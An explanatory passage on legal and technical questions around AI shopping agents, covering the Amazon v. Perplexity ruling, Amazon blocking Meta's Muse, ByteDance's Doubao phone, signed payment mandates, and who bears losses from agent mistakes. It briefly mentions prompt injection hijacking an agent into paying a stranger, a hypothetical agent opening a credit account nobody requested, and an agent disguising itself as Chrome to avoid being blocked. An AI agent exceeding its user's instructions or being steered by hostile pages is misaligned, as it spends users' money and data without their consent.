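Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that displayed people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it also had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held that it had broken the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) takes the case to mean that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords.

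The facts of Amazon's case look similar to those of the 2016 Power Ventures case, because Amazon, like Facebook, had told a company to stay out of accounts that users had let it use. The judges in Amazon's case distinguished the earlier one because the 2016 court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. The 2016 court analysed whether that access was authorised, a question the judges in Amazon's case did not reach.

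This leaves *Power Ventures* in force. If a later court found that an AI company had itself accessed a website, the user's consent might not protect that company after the website told it to stop. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that Perplexity may still face other legal problems.

### What the court did not decide

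The judges were ruling on a preliminary injunction, so they assessed whether Amazon was likely to win and did not give a final verdict. They limited their holding to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as those on civil wrongs, and whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gained access.

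That last reservation could matter for agents that run in the cloud. With Comet, the user's own computer contacts the shop. If an agent works in a remote browser while the user's laptop is closed, the developer's computer contacts the shop, and Perplexity's main argument no longer applies. A court might still decide that the user is operating a rented tool, but the August ruling doesn't settle that question.

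The ruling also doesn't settle what happens when an agent goes beyond the user's instructions. The judges described an agent that carries out tasks at the user's direction. If an agent opened a credit account the user had never mentioned, it would be harder to say that the user had chosen to enter that part of the site.

In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could bring claims against users instead of Perplexity. A ruling that protects the developer by treating the user as the one who enters the site may therefore leave the user more exposed to such claims.

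### Disclosure and the power to block

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its hacking claim. A shop that can't distinguish a customer from an agent will find it harder to investigate a strange order, or to warn customers when one developer's agent has a security fault. Amazon argued that attackers could hijack Comet's agent and steal customers' data, and the attack experiments covered earlier show that this is a real risk for browser agents in general. The risk varies greatly between models, and a shop can't tell from an agent's clicks how well it resists such attacks.

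However, the judges found Amazon's evidence weak. Its expert couldn't fully reproduce the reported risks, and only one involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also claimed to have addressed the risks. The judges were also unconvinced by the complaint that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, partly because customers had chosen to use the Assistant.

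The disclosure dispute centres on the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to each website to identify its name and version. Comet sends the same string as Chrome. Educated Guesswork explains that some other browsers do this too, because websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string still contains the words "Mozilla" and "Safari" for historical reasons. Compatibility is a fair reason to imitate Chrome, but it doesn't explain why Comet couldn't announce its agent in some other way.

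Perplexity had an obvious reason not to announce its agent to Amazon, which would have used the announcement to block it. Amazon has a commercial interest in blocking agents because it sells prominent places in its search results, and an agent can ignore them. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* describes shopping agents as a possible threat to that advertising income. Amazon is also developing its own shopping agents, including "Buy For Me" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

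Convenience is not the only reason to let users choose their software. Educated Guesswork argues that if a website could decide which software its visitors use, the same reasoning would let it ban browsers that block advertisements. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the law would also discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to collect information from websites.

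A rule that agents must identify themselves would be more reasonable if websites could refuse them only for good cause, such as a known security fault. Without that limit, the agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block. But someone would have to judge what counts as good cause, and as Goldman notes, websites need to turn away hostile traffic quickly.

### Since the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

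Amazon's next two moves relied on contract rather than hacking law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Shoppers saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon can prove that the facts about Comet's servers differ from the record the judges had, the August ruling may not help Perplexity much, because the judges tied it to that record.

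Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits an agent that advertises Amazon's products as part of its own service, but it suits a browser less well because people don't expect a browser maker to ask each website for permission.

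Perplexity's victory in August therefore didn't give users a dependable right to send an agent to Amazon. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. A shop can put up a technical barrier without a court order, though it may need one to stop a developer that keeps getting round the barrier.

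### The Doubao phone

In China, the owners of major apps settled a similar dispute within days, without going to court. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. ByteDance had built Doubao into the phone's operating system, so the assistant could read the screen and tap inside other companies' apps.

Users soon reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app owned by Tencent, was logging them out or warning them about an unusual environment. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that existing security checks might have been responsible. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat. On 5 December it announced wider restrictions on banking and payment apps, some games, and automated collection of rewards.

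ByteDance controlled the software and the phone's owner had consented, but the assistant was of little use in an app that logged the user out. The app owners did not have to prove that the assistant was dangerous or explain their checks publicly. The outcome came faster and cost less than in the American case, but it gave users no ruling to rely on and no obvious way to challenge the restrictions.

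### Proving whom an agent acts for

Websites might accept more agents if an agent could prove who had sent it and what it was allowed to do. South and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One digital token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do and until when.

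A ticket seller that accepted the third token could enforce its terms on its own servers. For example, it could let the agent buy a ticket but not change the password or cancel another booking.

These tokens depend on digital signatures. The signer has a private key, *sk*, and publishes a matching public key, *pk*. For a message *m*, the signer computes

σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

and anyone can then check that Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) is true. If someone changes a £60 limit in the message to £600, the check fails.

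Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs the ordinary web requests it sends to a shop. Each signature covers the shop's address, the time and whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop can therefore tell a recognised shopping agent from an unknown bot, and a thief can't reuse an old signature at another shop. The protocol suits browser agents because they can keep using the shop's normal pages.

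None of this requires a shop to accept the agent. Even if Comet signed every request, Amazon could still refuse them, and the signatures would make Comet's requests easier to recognise.

### The £60 ticket with a signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, adds proof of what the user agreed to buy. The original version has three kinds of signed record, called mandates. The York ticket example shows how they fit together, assuming the seller supports the protocol.

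1. The agent turns the request into an intent mandate. It specifies one single ticket to York on Friday morning, for less than £60 including extras, and expires at 6 p.m. It also contains the agent's own summary of what the user wants. The user reads it and signs it on their phone.
2. The agent finds the 9.15 train. The seller returns a basket with the ticket and the £54 total, and signs it, which commits the seller to that price.
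3. If the user is available, they check the basket and sign it too, which creates a cart mandate. If they aren't, the agent relies on the intent mandate, though the seller can insist that the user confirm.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the card issuer that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.
5. The seller takes the payment, and the signed records remain as evidence in case of a dispute.

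Software that compares the basket with the intent mandate could reject the earlier £63 basket with the hidden travel insurance. But if the total with insurance were under £60, the software, like a card limit, would miss it unless the mandate excluded insurance. The user would then have to notice the insurance in the basket.

The signatures prove that the holder of the user's key approved specific words and figures, and that nobody changed them afterwards. They can't prove that the agent understood the request. If the agent wrote down the wrong Friday and the user signed without checking, every signature would still be valid, even though the ticket would be useless. The experiments on approval suggest this would happen fairly often.

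A valid mandate also does not show that the agent chose well within its limits. Signatures help most against altered prices and false claims about what someone authorised, and they make it easier to find out later where a purchase went wrong.

### Who pays for a mistake

Under the law of agency, an employer whose human assistant buys the wrong ticket is generally bound by the purchase if the seller reasonably believed that the assistant had authority. The employer may be able to recover the loss if the assistant ignored instructions. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, much as the Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant.

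When an agent buys something for a user, the usual legal starting point is that the user made the purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A user is therefore unlikely to get a sale cancelled just because the agent made it.

| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss at first | What is unsettled |
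|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a £54 ticket for the wrong day | The user, unless the seller's terms allow a refund | Whether the developer owes the user anything |
| It pays £64, and the seller never knew about the £60 limit | The user | Whether breaking a clear instruction makes the developer liable |
| It pays £64 after the seller received the signed limit | Possibly the seller | Whether courts will treat a mandate like a known limit on a human agent's authority |
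| A hostile page makes it buy something for a stranger | The bank or card issuer, if the payment counts as unauthorised | Whether giving an agent the card authorises what a deceived agent does |

The third row follows from a rule about human agents. A seller who knows that an assistant may spend only £60 can't reasonably rely on the assistant's authority to spend £64. A signed mandate might therefore shift some losses to sellers, which would give them a reason to check it.

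British and EU rules let people cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but not train tickets or other passenger transport. The same rules generally stop a seller from charging for an optional extra, such as a seat reservation, because the buyer left a pre-ticked box unchanged. That protection should still apply if an agent leaves the box ticked. It is less clear what happens if the agent ticks a box that its user would have left empty.

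The law on mistakes may also need to adapt. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that software made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew, because the program always did what it was written to do. A language model may take different actions on different runs, so its developer may not have had a particular purchase in mind, and the user may not have known about it either.

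American rules on electronic transfers from bank accounts generally protect consumers from unauthorised transfers. This protection doesn't cover transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The exception was written with a human borrower in mind. In a prompt injection attack, the user has given access to software, and a stranger hijacks the software to make a payment. There is a good argument that this payment is unauthorised, but a bank could reply that the user's own tool made it.

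The user could also try to recover the loss from the developer, whose terms of service will often limit what it has to pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It allows claims for injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted personal data, but not for purely financial losses. A user could therefore have a claim under the directive if an agent destroyed their family photographs, but not if it bought a ticket for the wrong day.
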